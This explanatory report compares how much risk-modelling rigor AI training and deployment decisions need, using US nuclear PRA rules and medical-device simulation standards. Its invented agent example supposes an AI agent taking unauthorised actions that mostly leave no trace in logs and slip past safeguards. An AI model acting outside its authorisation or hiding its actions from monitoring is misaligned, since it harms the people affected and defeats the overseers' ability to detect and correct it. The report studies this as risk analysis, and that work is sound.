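# How rigorous a risk model each AI development and deployment decision should require

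## Risk models, levels of rigor and the five decisions

Companies that build large general-purpose AI models make five decisions over the life of each model: whether to continue a training run, whether to use the model inside the company, whether to sell access to it, whether to let customers train it further, and whether to publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Any of these steps can expose people outside the company to harm, such as an attack that the model made easier or a damaging action by the model itself. A company can estimate that risk in an afternoon, or it can spend months on the estimate and have outsiders check it. No published standard specifies how much work each decision requires, although nuclear regulators have long had rules for matching the analysis to the decision.

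### What a risk model contains

A risk model is an explicit account of how harm could occur, with estimates of how likely and how severe each scenario is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modeling into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches likelihoods and severities to those steps. They argue that neither part is of much use alone, because estimates leave out some of the risk unless they are based on scenarios, and decision-makers can't weigh scenarios that have no estimates.

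Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed a detailed procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, using AI-assisted cyberattacks as their case. The analyst first chooses scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that the steps of the attack succeed, and the damage from a success. The analyst estimates these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, as a baseline, and then asks experts how far a model with given test results would shift each one. The experts give a most likely value and a range. A computer simulation draws from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of total harm, from which the analyst can calculate, for example, the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given sum.

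Two invented examples, used from here on, show the arithmetic in its barest form. The first concerns misuse. Attackers make 10 attempts a year at a severe attack, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 if they do not have the model and 0.0015 if they do:

- without the model: 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 severe events a year
- with the model: 10 × 0.0015 = 0.015 severe events a year

The model therefore adds 0.005 severe events a year, or one every 200 years on average.

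In the second example nobody intends harm. A company runs the model 1,000,000 times a year as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. In each run there is a 0.00001 chance of an action that nobody authorised, a 0.1 chance that no safeguard stops the action, and a 0.001 chance that an unstopped action turns out to be severe:

- 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.001 severe events a year

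That is ten unauthorised actions a year, of which one gets past the safeguards, and a severe event once in a thousand years.

Each factor in the multiplication must be estimated assuming the earlier events have occurred. Suppose engineers measured the 0.1 on ordinary mistakes, which show up in the logs, but most unauthorised actions leave no trace there. The true figure could then be close to 1, which would raise the result about tenfold, to about 0.01. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

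### Capability tests and capability thresholds

Before a release, developers mostly measure capability, such as whether a model can solve a set of hacking exercises or answer expert questions about pathogens. A capability score is an input to a risk model. In the misuse example, it could help an analyst estimate the rise from 0.001 to 0.0015 in the probability that an attempt causes a severe event, but not the number of attempts. If easy access to the model also tempted more people to try, and attempts doubled from 10 to 20, the expected number of severe events would be 0.03 a year. The increase would be 0.02, four times the original increase, even with the same test score.

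Test scores need care even when used as inputs to a risk model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, and that small differences in prompting can change the results. It also finds little guidance on how to use test results in a risk model.

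A capability test comes close to settling how much risk a model adds to an attack scenario only when skilled testers with ample tools cannot get useful help from it on any step. The model then adds almost no risk, however many people attempt the attack. If the testers do get useful help, the added risk still has to be estimated.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It is organized as an argument, whereas a risk model follows the order of events. Murray and colleagues regard the two as complementary, because a risk model can supply the evidence for a claim such as "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". According to Touzet and colleagues, a safety case cannot do the same for a risk model, because safety cases do not aim to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihoods.

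In their published policies, developers mostly base decisions on models' capabilities. These policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, describe how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. They center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that these thresholds, which use capability as a proxy for risk, are the most common form of risk acceptance criterion in frontier AI. They contrast this with US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

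*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. None stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability, and none published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Ten scored 10 percent or less on tracking outside conditions such as the abilities of attackers, so in the misuse example they had not committed to tracking the number of attempts.

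Some frameworks contain parts of a risk model. Meta's framework sets out threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome, and xAI's traces five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score, but apparently does not connect the score to any scenario.

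These findings should be discounted somewhat. Touzet, Murray and Stelling all did this work at SaferAI, which develops its own risk-modelling methods and helped write one of the twelve frameworks, G42's. The reviewers themselves describe the benchmark behind the scores as aspirational. They also read only the frameworks, and a company may do more in private than it promises in public. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they scored. However, the documents contain no probabilities, and that finding does not depend on how anyone weights the criteria.

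Developers have reason to work this way because they can test a capability before release, whereas estimates of the probability of a catastrophe rest largely on expert judgement. Murray and colleagues concede that there is too little data on realised harm to validate such risk models well. But setting a capability threshold also requires a judgement about risk. A company that requires stronger safeguards at one level of capability and not at a lower one has implicitly judged how much risk is tolerable below the threshold, and outsiders cannot check that figure because the company has not stated it.

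### What makes a risk model rigorous

Rigor is how complete, detailed, system-specific, realistic and independently checked a risk model is. The nuclear industry has the most developed vocabulary for it. The industry uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to list accident scenarios and calculate their frequencies and consequences, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a plant operator's PRA is good enough to rely on. Under the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), staff judge a PRA by its scope, level of detail, conformance with accepted technical elements and representation of the actual plant. The guide also covers peer review, and key assumptions and sources of uncertainty. Applied to AI, these considerations divide rigor into six parts.

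Scope is the range of harms, actors and circumstances that a risk model covers. A risk model that covers only the misuse example leaves out unauthorised actions, however good its figures are. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read cover two to four kinds of risk, and none commits the company to a process for finding unlisted kinds.

Detail is how far the analyst breaks each scenario down. The success probability of 0.0015 could be a single guess, or the product of separate estimates for gaining access, avoiding detection and causing damage, each of which can be tested against its own evidence.

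Technical method is how the figures are produced, such as whether experts answer structured questions or just give a show of hands, and whether failure rates are measured or recalled from memory. More precise figures don't always mean a better method. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends bands an order of magnitude wide for likelihood and severity, because exact probabilities are not justified for novel or very rare events.

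A risk model of an AI system can easily stop matching the actual system. NRC's web page *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* (last updated March 2025) calls for a model of the plant as built and operated, or as designed if it does not exist yet. The AI equivalent of that plant is the version of the AI model that people will use, with the same tools, permissions and safeguards. A company can change any of these in a day, so a risk estimate for last month's version may no longer apply.

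The treatment of uncertainty covers the ranges around the estimates and, more usefully, the assumptions the result depends on most. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that AI assessments often don't document these assumptions, so nobody can tell when one has failed. In the second example, the crucial assumption is the value of 0.1 for safeguards.

Independent review would be the hardest part for AI developers to copy. In the nuclear case, qualified reviewers compare a PRA with a consensus standard, so NRC staff can concentrate on the key assumptions and on whatever the reviewers flagged. AI has no comparable standard. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. They add that testers who see only a model's outputs cannot do a rigorous safety assessment.

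Strength in one part of a risk model does not make up for weakness in another. For example, if a company simulates an AI model and then gives it new tools, even an elaborate simulation no longer describes the current system.

The three rigor tiers below are this reference's own working scale for comparing decisions, and no regulator or standards body uses them. They are loosely modeled on the "capability categories" in the US nuclear PRA standard, where "capability" means what an analysis can support, not what an AI model can do. Older editions had three categories. The current one, ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), has two, because the responsible committee removed Category III in the 2022 edition. According to the foreword, Category II already envisions refined and realistic analysis of the elements that matter most to risk,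 and a standard of minimum requirements need not codify more. The American Nuclear Society, which jointly publishes the standard, lists the removal among the significant changes in its announcement (ANS (2024)), and a companion ANS standard dropped the category for the same reason. The NRC has been slower to adopt new editions. Its 2020 guide endorses the 2009 edition, and in March 2025 the agency was still planning to endorse the 2022 edition.

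The committee's reasoning also counts against a third tier for AI, because it suggests that a properly done Tier 2 analysis is enough. For some decisions, though, it may be worth having outsiders reproduce the result, because AI developers lack the common standard and established review process that support Category II. Those make it likely that two competent teams would analyse the same nuclear plant in similar ways. Without them, two competent AI teams could reach very different results. The nuclear model is also a loose fit because the US standard excludes sabotage and terrorism, as ANS notes, while the misuse example is entirely about deliberate attack.

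| Part of rigor | Tier 1: bounding estimate | Tier 2: quantified model of the main scenarios | Tier 3: full-scope model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All relevant scenarios, in coarse groups | The main scenarios, with reasons for omitting others | All identified scenarios and their interactions |
| Detail | One pessimistic figure per group | Separate figures for attempts, steps, safeguards and harm | Every step that could change the decision |
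| Technical method | Multiplication of upper limits | Measurements and structured expert judgement | As Tier 2, with a comparison of rival models |
| Fit to the system | Assumptions at least as bad as the real system | Tests of the actual version and its safeguards | The same under realistic use, with updates after changes |
| Uncertainty | Absorbed by the pessimism | Ranges and key assumptions | Ranges carried through the whole model |
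| Review | A second analyst | Independent experts who can see the evidence | Outsiders reproduce the decisive results |

A bounding estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to show that the true risk lies below some limit. In the misuse example, a Tier 1 analyst might assume 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.005 probability of success with the model. The analyst would also assume that no attack would succeed without the model, which makes the estimated increase in risk as large as possible. The increase is then at most 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 severe events a year. If the company could defend a risk of that size, it could stop the analysis there. If it could not, it would need a better risk model, because the bound is twenty times the best estimate of 0.005 and so does not show that the release is too dangerous. The bound also depends on the assumptions being pessimistic enough, since the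 true increase could exceed 0.1 if 20 attempts a year is too low.

### The five decisions

The five decisions differ in what the developer can still control afterwards. A decision that leaves the developer more control can be riskier than one that leaves less. For example, an agent with wide permissions inside a company may be riskier than a weak model that anyone can download.

A company that continues a training run still holds the only copies of the model, barring theft. It can halt the run, return to an earlier saved version or delete the model, though it cannot undo anything the model has done through tools connected to the outside world.

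In internal deployment, the company that built a model uses it for practical work. The company chooses the users, sets the permissions and can switch the model off, but the model may already be working on the company's own code and security systems.

An API lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. When access is public, strangers decide what to ask. The developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

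Fine-tuning access lets customers train the model further on their own data while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can screen the data, test the altered model and shut it down, but its test results for the original model no longer describe the one the customer is running.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can run and alter the model. The developer can stop distributing the files and publish warnings or improved versions, but it cannot recall the copies, see how people use them or prevent anyone from removing the safeguards.

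## How US nuclear regulators match the analysis to the decision

Nuclear plant operators often want to change a plant's equipment or procedures after the NRC has licensed it. For example, an operator might want to test some valves less often, or keep the reactor running longer while a backup generator is under repair. Such changes can save money but can also make an accident slightly more likely. The operator may need the NRC's approval if a change affects the plant's licensing basis, which is the set of requirements and commitments its license depends on.

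The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how an operator can use a PRA to support this kind of request. It covers how large an increase in risk the agency will consider and how much analysis the operator needs to do.

The guide describes one acceptable method, and operators may use others. Many requests never involve a PRA. When a proposed change fits positions that NRC staff have already approved, the staff generally use traditional engineering analysis alone to decide. They normally consider risk analysis only when an operator asks for more than those positions allow.

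The NRC chose to permit only small increases in risk, although in theory it could have let operators drop every measure beyond "adequate protection", the level of safety that the agency must ensure regardless of cost. It set this limit partly because risk estimates are uncertain and partly because new safety problems continue to emerge even in a mature industry.

### The five principles

The NRC expects a proposed change to satisfy five principles:

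1. The change meets current regulations, unless the operator is explicitly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, the practice of protecting the public with several successive layers of safeguards.
3. It maintains sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects of the change.

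Only the fourth principle calls for a comparison between a risk estimate and a number. The others limit how much that comparison can decide.

Defence in depth in a nuclear plant has four layers: a robust design that prevents trouble from starting, systems that prevent core damage if it does, a containment that holds radioactive material if the core is damaged, and measures such as evacuation to protect people from any release. According to the NRC, these layers help account for unforeseen failure mechanisms, which therefore appear in neither the PRA nor the engineering analysis. A low calculated risk cannot show that a layer is unnecessary if the layer exists to deal with events outside the calculation.

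Operators judge the effect on these layers by working through seven considerations. These include whether a single cause could now disable several components, whether the change creates new opportunities for human error, and whether the plant would rely too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. Suppose an operator wants to remove an installed pump and have staff connect a portable one in an emergency. The PRA might show almost no increase in risk if the analyst assumes that staff nearly always succeed. The operator would still have to justify relying on staff, because the NRC prefers engineered systems for essential safety functions.

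Safety margins are the gap between what a plant can withstand and the conditions its safety analysis predicts. An operator can show that these margins remain sufficient by meeting the approved codes and the acceptance criteria in the plant's existing safety analysis, or by proposing revised criteria that still leave room for errors in the analysis and data.

Monitoring is meant to catch mistakes in the original estimate. The operator chooses measurements that track the relevant risk and would reveal a decline in performance long before it threatened public health. When the estimate is uncertain, the NRC expects the operator to introduce the change in phases.

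The operator should also describe the benefits of any change that increases risk, and those benefits should be in proportion to the increase. The staff weigh all of this together, and a good PRA result does not entitle the operator to approval.

### Limits on the increase and on the total

For the fourth principle, the NRC uses two measures of risk. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. Large early release frequency (LERF) is the expected number, per reactor per year, of large radioactive releases that happen too early to protect the public effectively. A CDF of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year means that one reactor would have, on average, one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation.

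The NRC compares both measures with acceptance guidelines, numbers that inform a decision without settling it alone. Some of them apply to the plant's total risk. The others are change-in-risk limits, which apply to the increase that a particular decision causes. Together they divide proposed changes into three regions, with all figures per reactor-year:

| Region | Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | How the NRC treats the request |
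|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it without a calculation of the total |
| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the operator reasonably shows that the total is below 10⁻⁴ for CDF or 10⁻⁵ for LERF |
| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

A change has to satisfy the guidelines for both measures. If it clearly reduces a measure, it satisfies the fourth principle for that measure, and the operator does not need to calculate the total.

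In Region III, an operator can omit the full CDF calculation, but it must still take account of what it already knows about the plant. If there are signs that the plant's CDF is considerably higher than 10⁻⁴, the NRC wants the operator to look for ways to lower it. Such signs include a partial analysis that already puts CDF above 10⁻⁴, a newly identified vulnerability, or a worrying operating history. The operator may have to justify not lowering CDF before the agency will consider even a very small increase.

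### A worked example

Take an invented plant with a CDF of 3×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or about one core-damage accident in 33,000 years. Its operator proposes three separate changes:

| Proposed change | Increase in CDF | Total afterwards | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test some valves less often | 8×10⁻⁷ | 3.08×10⁻⁵ | III |
| Run for longer with a backup generator out of service | 4×10⁻⁶ | 3.4×10⁻⁵ | II |
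| Remove a backup pump | 2×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁵ | I |

The NRC would consider the valve change whether or not the operator had calculated the plant's total CDF. It would consider the generator change because the total, about a third of 10⁻⁴, is low enough. The pump change would leave the total at half the guideline, but the NRC would not normally consider it, because the limit on how much risk a single change can add applies even to plants with a low calculated total.

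The guideline for total risk matters more at a riskier plant. If the CDF were 2×10⁻⁴, the generator change would fail this guideline because the operator could not show a total below 10⁻⁴. The valve change would still fall in Region III, but the NRC would press the operator to reduce the plant's risk.

LERF can change the result. Suppose the valves help to seal the containment, and testing them less often raises LERF by 3×10⁻⁷. The change is then in Region III for CDF but Region II for LERF, so the operator has to show that total LERF is below 10⁻⁵.

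Small increases can also accumulate. Three changes that each add 8×10⁻⁷ add 2.4×10⁻⁶ in total, which would fall in Region II if the operator proposed them as one change. NRC expects the decision process to track this cumulative effect. If an operator bundles several changes into one request and any of them increases risk, the operator must quantify the contribution of each. The operator should not offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with improvements that help only in rare ones, such as earthquakes. Otherwise, an operator could use an uncertain estimate about earthquakes to justify a real increase in the risk from more likely events.

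### What sets the depth of the analysis

The acceptance guidelines assume a full-scope PRA, which covers hazards inside the plant, such as fires and floods, and external ones, such as earthquakes and high winds. It also covers operation at full power, at low power and during shutdown. Many plants have narrower PRAs, which the NRC accepts for many purposes. How much analysis it expects depends mainly on how heavily the decision relies on the PRA, how large the change is, how close the results are to a guideline, and whether anything missing from the PRA could alter the outcome.

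The more an operator relies on the PRA to justify a change, the better the PRA must be. For the valve change, the operator might rely mostly on engineering evidence, such as years of test records showing that the valves rarely fail, and use the PRA as a check. The staff would then place less emphasis on the model's scope and precision. If the operator's only argument is that the calculated increase in risk is small, the staff would examine the calculation much more closely.

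Larger changes generally require more analysis. If a change may have a substantial impact, the operator may need an in-depth PRA that captures the whole effect. Less analysis may be enough if the change reduces risk or increases it very slightly, or if compensating measures convincingly keep the increase very small. When the operator needs those measures to meet the guidelines, the PRA should include them, so that the operator cannot simply assert that they work.

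How much of a plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) a decision requires depends on how much of the plant it affects, which is distinct from the size of the change. On its web page about technical guidance, NRC gives the example of a longer permitted outage for a diesel generator, which may require only part of the PRA. Sorting all of a plant's equipment by its importance to safety may require the complete model. The PRA has to be acceptable in both cases, and the part used has to include whatever the operator is changing. If a change affects valves that the PRA doesn't model, the analyst must add them or assess their effect by other means.

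An estimate close to a guideline needs more detailed support because a small error could move the change into another region. The valve change, at 8×10⁻⁷, therefore needs more support than a change of 5×10⁻⁸ would, although both are in Region III. If the true increase is 25% higher than the estimate, it is 10⁻⁶. For the invented plant, that error would have little practical effect, since the operator would only have to show a total CDF below 10⁻⁴ and already has a figure of about 3×10⁻⁵. It would take a larger error to move the generator change into another region, but the effect would be more serious. If the true increase were more than two and a half times the estimate, it would exceed 10⁻⁵, and the NRC would not normally consider the request.

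The same reasoning applies to gaps in the PRA. Suppose the estimate of 4×10⁻⁶ for the generator change leaves out earthquakes, which can cut off outside power and make backup generators essential. If the operator can show that earthquakes add at most 5×10⁻⁷, the total increase is no more than 4.5×10⁻⁶, so the change stays in Region II and the operator can leave earthquakes out of the detailed model. If earthquakes could add as much as 7×10⁻⁶, the total increase could reach 1.1×10⁻⁵, which is in Region I. Earthquakes could then change the decision, so the NRC's policy is that the operator should assess them with a PRA that meets the relevant standard, provided that the NRC staff have endorsed one.

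The NRC's own review also becomes more intensive near the boundaries. An operator whose results approach or slightly exceed a guideline should identify the main contributors to the risk and explain how realistically it modeled them. It should also report the cumulative effect of earlier changes, describe any extra burden on the plant's staff, and discuss whether it could achieve the same benefit with a smaller increase in risk.

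### When a simpler analysis is enough

The NRC allows a simple bounding analysis, without a detailed study of uncertainty, when the result is very small compared with the guideline. Suppose an operator wants to remove a redundant sensor. The analyst assumes that every event in which the sensor might have helped now leads to core damage, and still gets an increase in core damage frequency of only 2×10⁻⁸, one-fiftieth of the 10⁻⁶ guideline. The real increase is probably much smaller, but the decision doesn't require a more precise estimate.

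As in the misuse example, a high bound leaves the decision open. If similar assumptions gave 3×10⁻⁵ for the generator change, the change might still belong in any of the three regions. The operator would then replace the most pessimistic assumptions with realistic ones until the result fell clearly in one region or it became clear that the change was too risky. In the NRC's view, this added detail is typically necessary only when the results challenge a decision boundary.

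The operator can often argue that a change reduces risk without calculating a number, if it understands what causes accidents at the plant and which of those causes the change affects. A qualitative argument may also be enough for hazards the PRA leaves out, if the results for everything else are far below the guidelines. The closer those results are to the guidelines, the more convincing the argument has to be, and eventually the operator may have to extend the PRA.

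Operators can also avoid some analysis by making the change itself more cautious. For example, if a PRA does not cover shutdown, the operator can design the change to have no effect during shutdown, which makes the gap irrelevant. Operators have used a similar approach when sorting equipment by its importance to safety. They treat an item as highly significant unless there is compelling evidence that its significance is low, accepting stricter requirements in exchange for doing less analysis.

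On the three-tier scale, these bounding analyses correspond to Tier 1, and a PRA that follows current good practice corresponds roughly to Tier 2. The NRC expected current good practice, which the nuclear standard calls Capability Category II, to be acceptable for most applications, but said that a lower category might be enough for some requirements and that specific requirements might call for a higher one. This gives only limited support to the idea of a Tier 3 for exceptional decisions, because the NRC wrote the guide in 2018, before the standards committee removed the highest category, and did not name any decision that needed that category.

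### Means, and uncertainty that the mean leaves out

A PRA can produce a range of possible values for CDF, and the NRC compares the mean of that range with the guideline. The NRC says it uses the mean because it developed the guidelines with means in mind. Analysts can also add the mean contributions from fires, earthquakes and other hazards to get the mean for the plant, which they generally cannot do with medians or most likely values.

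The mean also gives weight to unlikely but serious possibilities. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 90 percent chance that a change adds 5×10⁻⁷ to CDF and a 10 percent chance that it adds 10⁻⁵:

- mean increase: (0.9 × 5×10⁻⁷) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁵) = 1.45×10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

The most likely value is in Region III, but the one-in-ten chance of a much larger increase puts the mean in Region II. An operator that reported only the most likely value would have left out that chance, which is the main reason for concern.

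The mean is harder to calculate when several parts of a model depend on the same uncertain figure. For example, suppose an accident happens only if two identical pumps both fail, and the analyst thinks each pump's probability of failure is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.009. The mean for each pump is 0.005, and multiplying the two means gives 0.000025. This is too low, because pumps of the same type share the same true probability. If they fail independently once that probability is fixed, the correct mean is the average of 0.001² and 0.009², which is 0.000041, or 64 percent higher. NRC lets operators skip this correction if they can show that it does not matter to the decision, for instance because few of the important scenarios use the same figure more than once.

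All of this deals with parameter uncertainty, or doubt about the numbers that go into a model. The NRC distinguishes it from model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model describes the process correctly, and from completeness uncertainty, which comes from whatever the analyst has left out. Model uncertainty arises, for example, when specialists disagree about how to represent the behavior of plant staff in an emergency. An analyst can sometimes assign a probability to each competing model and include all the models in the mean, but those probabilities are subjective, and often the analyst has to choose one model.

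The operator must therefore test whether another reasonable choice would change the outcome. It looks in particular for assumptions that would move the result closer to unacceptable, then either recalculates with them or explains why they do not apply to the plant. The search need not be exhaustive. An alternative counts as reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and it has at least as sound a basis as the assumption in the model. This standard depends on broad agreement among experts. Where they have no settled methods, it could exclude very little or exclude a correct but unpopular view.

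Completeness is even harder to deal with. Analysts could model some of the omitted hazards with more work, but there is no accepted method for others. The guide's example is the influence of a plant's organization on its safety. The NRC accepts the lack of a method as a limitation of the technology. Operators can enlarge the analysis, apply stricter guidelines or argue that the missing items are unimportant to the change, but none of these shows how large a risk is when nobody knows how to calculate it. Defence in depth and monitoring have to protect against such risks.

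### Why the boundaries are deliberately blurred

The guide's charts use shading instead of sharp lines between the regions, and the NRC calls the boundary values indicative. The agency says it wants to keep its discretion in licensing decisions, and that a PRA is too approximate to assign a change to a region by its numerical result alone. For example, increases of 9.9×10⁻⁷ and 1.01×10⁻⁶ fall on opposite sides of a boundary, but no PRA can reliably distinguish them.

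An operator may therefore argue that a change in Region I should be treated as if it were in Region II, or one in Region II as if it were in Region III. Suppose that more than half of the estimated 2×10⁻⁵ increase for the pump change comes from a very pessimistic assumption about fires. The operator could argue to the NRC that a realistic treatment might bring the increase below 10⁻⁵. It could also point to benefits that the PRA does not capture, but it should then look just as hard for harms that the PRA omits, such as a heavier workload for the control room.

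The drawback of this flexibility is that an applicant with enough resources can nearly always find something pessimistic in its own model, and it has less reason to look for optimistic assumptions. The arrangement is tolerable because the operator argues the case and a separate body with access to the application decides it. When operators approve changes themselves, the NRC does not allow them to treat the guidelines as met if the figures exceed them. An operator that wants to argue for an exception must submit the change for review.

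### The 2026 proposal to let operators use risk figures themselves

Operators already make some changes without asking the NRC first. 10 CFR 50.59 permits a change if it meets a list of criteria. Among other things, the change must cause no more than a "minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction. Operators decide whether an increase is minimal using engineering judgement and other largely qualitative methods. When the NRC last rewrote the criteria in 1999, it did not allow operators to use PRA results in that decision.

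The NRC now wants to give operators the option of using PRA results to show that an increase is minimal. It proposed this in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (NRC, 2026), as part of a large package of reforms announced on July 1 in response to an executive order that directed it to revise its regulations. The PRA would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC would need to have found the PRA acceptable in an earlier application. The operator would also have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins, and the regulation's other criteria would still apply.

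The numerical limits appear in ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter of July 24 from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a committee that advises the NRC on technical matters:

| Measure, per reactor-year | Limit on the increase | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| CDF | Below 5×10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁴ |
| LERF | Below 5×10⁻⁸ | Below 10⁻⁵ |

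The limits on the increase are half the upper limits of Region III. An operator would also need to know the plant's total risk, which Regulatory Guide 1.174 does not generally require for changes this small. The proposal therefore requires more knowledge of the plant than an ordinary Region III request does, even though smaller changes usually justify a simpler analysis. This may be because no NRC reviewer would examine the change beforehand. The NRC would have to do much of the checking earlier, when it accepted the PRA, or later, through inspections.

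None of the three changes at the invented plant would qualify. The valve change comes closest, but its CDF increase of 8×10⁻⁷ exceeds the limit of 5×10⁻⁷. If the operator lengthened the interval between tests by less, it might cut that increase to 4×10⁻⁷, which would meet the limit. It would also need to keep the increase in LERF below 5×10⁻⁸. In the version where the valves help to seal the containment, halving the LERF increase from 3×10⁻⁷ to 1.5×10⁻⁷ would still leave it at three times the limit.

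An operator might also try to make the valve change in two steps of 4×10⁻⁷ each. The limit on total CDF would do little to prevent this, because the plant is 7×10⁻⁵ below it, which leaves room for more than 170 such increases. To stop operators from splitting large changes into small ones, the NRC would need to treat related changes as one or limit how much CDF could rise over time.

ACRS supports the proposal overall and considers it consistent with decades of practice. Using PRA results directly raises questions about the quality of each PRA, its treatment of uncertainty and the effect of later updates, but ACRS thinks long experience with peer review shows that the industry can manage these issues.

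ACRS is mainly concerned about the parts of the decision that aren't quantified. The draft guidance covers the PRA and the permitted frequencies in considerable detail. It also asks operators to document and justify how they have maintained defence in depth and safety margins, but gives little explanation of what would count as adequate. Assessing these takes a good deal of qualitative judgement. NRC staff check that judgement when they review a request under Regulatory Guide 1.174, whereas the proposal would leave it to the operator alone. ACRS recommends that the staff concentrate on these assessments in their early audits and inspections, and revise the guidance if they find problems.

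Audits after the fact are a weaker check than prior approval, since the plant may already have been operating with the change for some time. They are probably adequate when the increase in risk is very small and the operator can reverse the change. They would help less if a poor judgement about defence in depth exposed the plant to an accident that its PRA did not include, because the calculated increase would still look small.

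The package also contains a separate rule on the credibility of computer models, and Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* puts the whole package at just over 550 pages. The committee warned that the package's breadth and the speed of its development could lead to contradictions. In its presentation slides, NRC asks for comments on whether the new route under 50.59 would work for plants that use digital systems.

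As of early October 2026, the proposal does not appear to be final. It was published on July 16, according to the committee's letter, so the 45-day comment period ended around the end of August. In June, the NRC issued a final guide on risk-informed evaluation of plant changes, Regulatory Guide 1.261, but NRC (2026) presents it as a separate document, and it does not put the proposed limits into effect. The NRC could still change the limits before adopting them.

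## What should raise or lower the required rigor

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, an operator needs more analysis when it relies heavily on a probabilistic risk assessment or when the result is close to a guideline. Makers of medical devices follow a similar rule for computer simulations, and the NRC has proposed one for the simulations that nuclear operators use. In both fields, a company must check a model more thoroughly when a decision relies more on it or when a wrong decision would be worse. These two factors are a good start for AI, but they don't cover whether a developer could notice and reverse a mistake.

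### Reliance on the model and the cost of a wrong decision

The medical rule comes from V&V 40, a standard that the engineering society ASME published in 2018. The two Vs stand for verification, which checks that software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that the results match reality. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, a simulation's credibility should be proportional to how much a company relies on it as evidence about a device.

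The company first writes down the question it wants to answer and exactly how the simulation will help answer it. It then considers how much the model influences the decision and what the consequence would be if the model is incorrect, the two factors described in *Stage 3*, guidance from CMAC, a British research centre for medicines manufacturing. Together these factors determine how credible the simulation has to be, and so how much verification and validation it needs.

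Suppose a company designs a heart pump and simulates the blood flow to predict whether the pump will damage blood cells. If the company uses the simulation only to choose which prototypes to test on the bench, the tests will probably catch any error. If the simulation replaces those tests, an error could reach patients, so the same software needs much stronger evidence of its accuracy. A simulation of the pump's noise would need less evidence, even if the company relied on it completely.

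The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) applies this approach to the simulations that device makers submit for review. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, points out that V&V 40 implicitly assumes a company can compare its simulation with new, well-controlled bench tests. The FDA guidance accepts more kinds of evidence, which it groups into eight categories. AI developers would need similar flexibility because nobody can stage a catastrophe to test a risk model. They would have to rely on evidence such as incident records and tests of single steps in a scenario.

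The FDA guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. A risk model that multiplies expert estimates, as in the misuse example, is neither type. The principle of grading the required rigor still applies to AI, but most of the methods for checking a simulation cannot be carried over.

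The nuclear version is a proposed regulation, 10 CFR 50.221, in the same 2026 package that would let operators use risk figures under 10 CFR 50.59. An operator now generally needs a license amendment to change an analysis method described in its safety report, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. The proposed rule would let operators set up programs to verify and validate their simulations and quantify the uncertainty. Once the NRC had approved a program for a particular method, the operator could change that method without another review if the new version met the program's criteria. The amount of checking would have to match the risk from the simulation.

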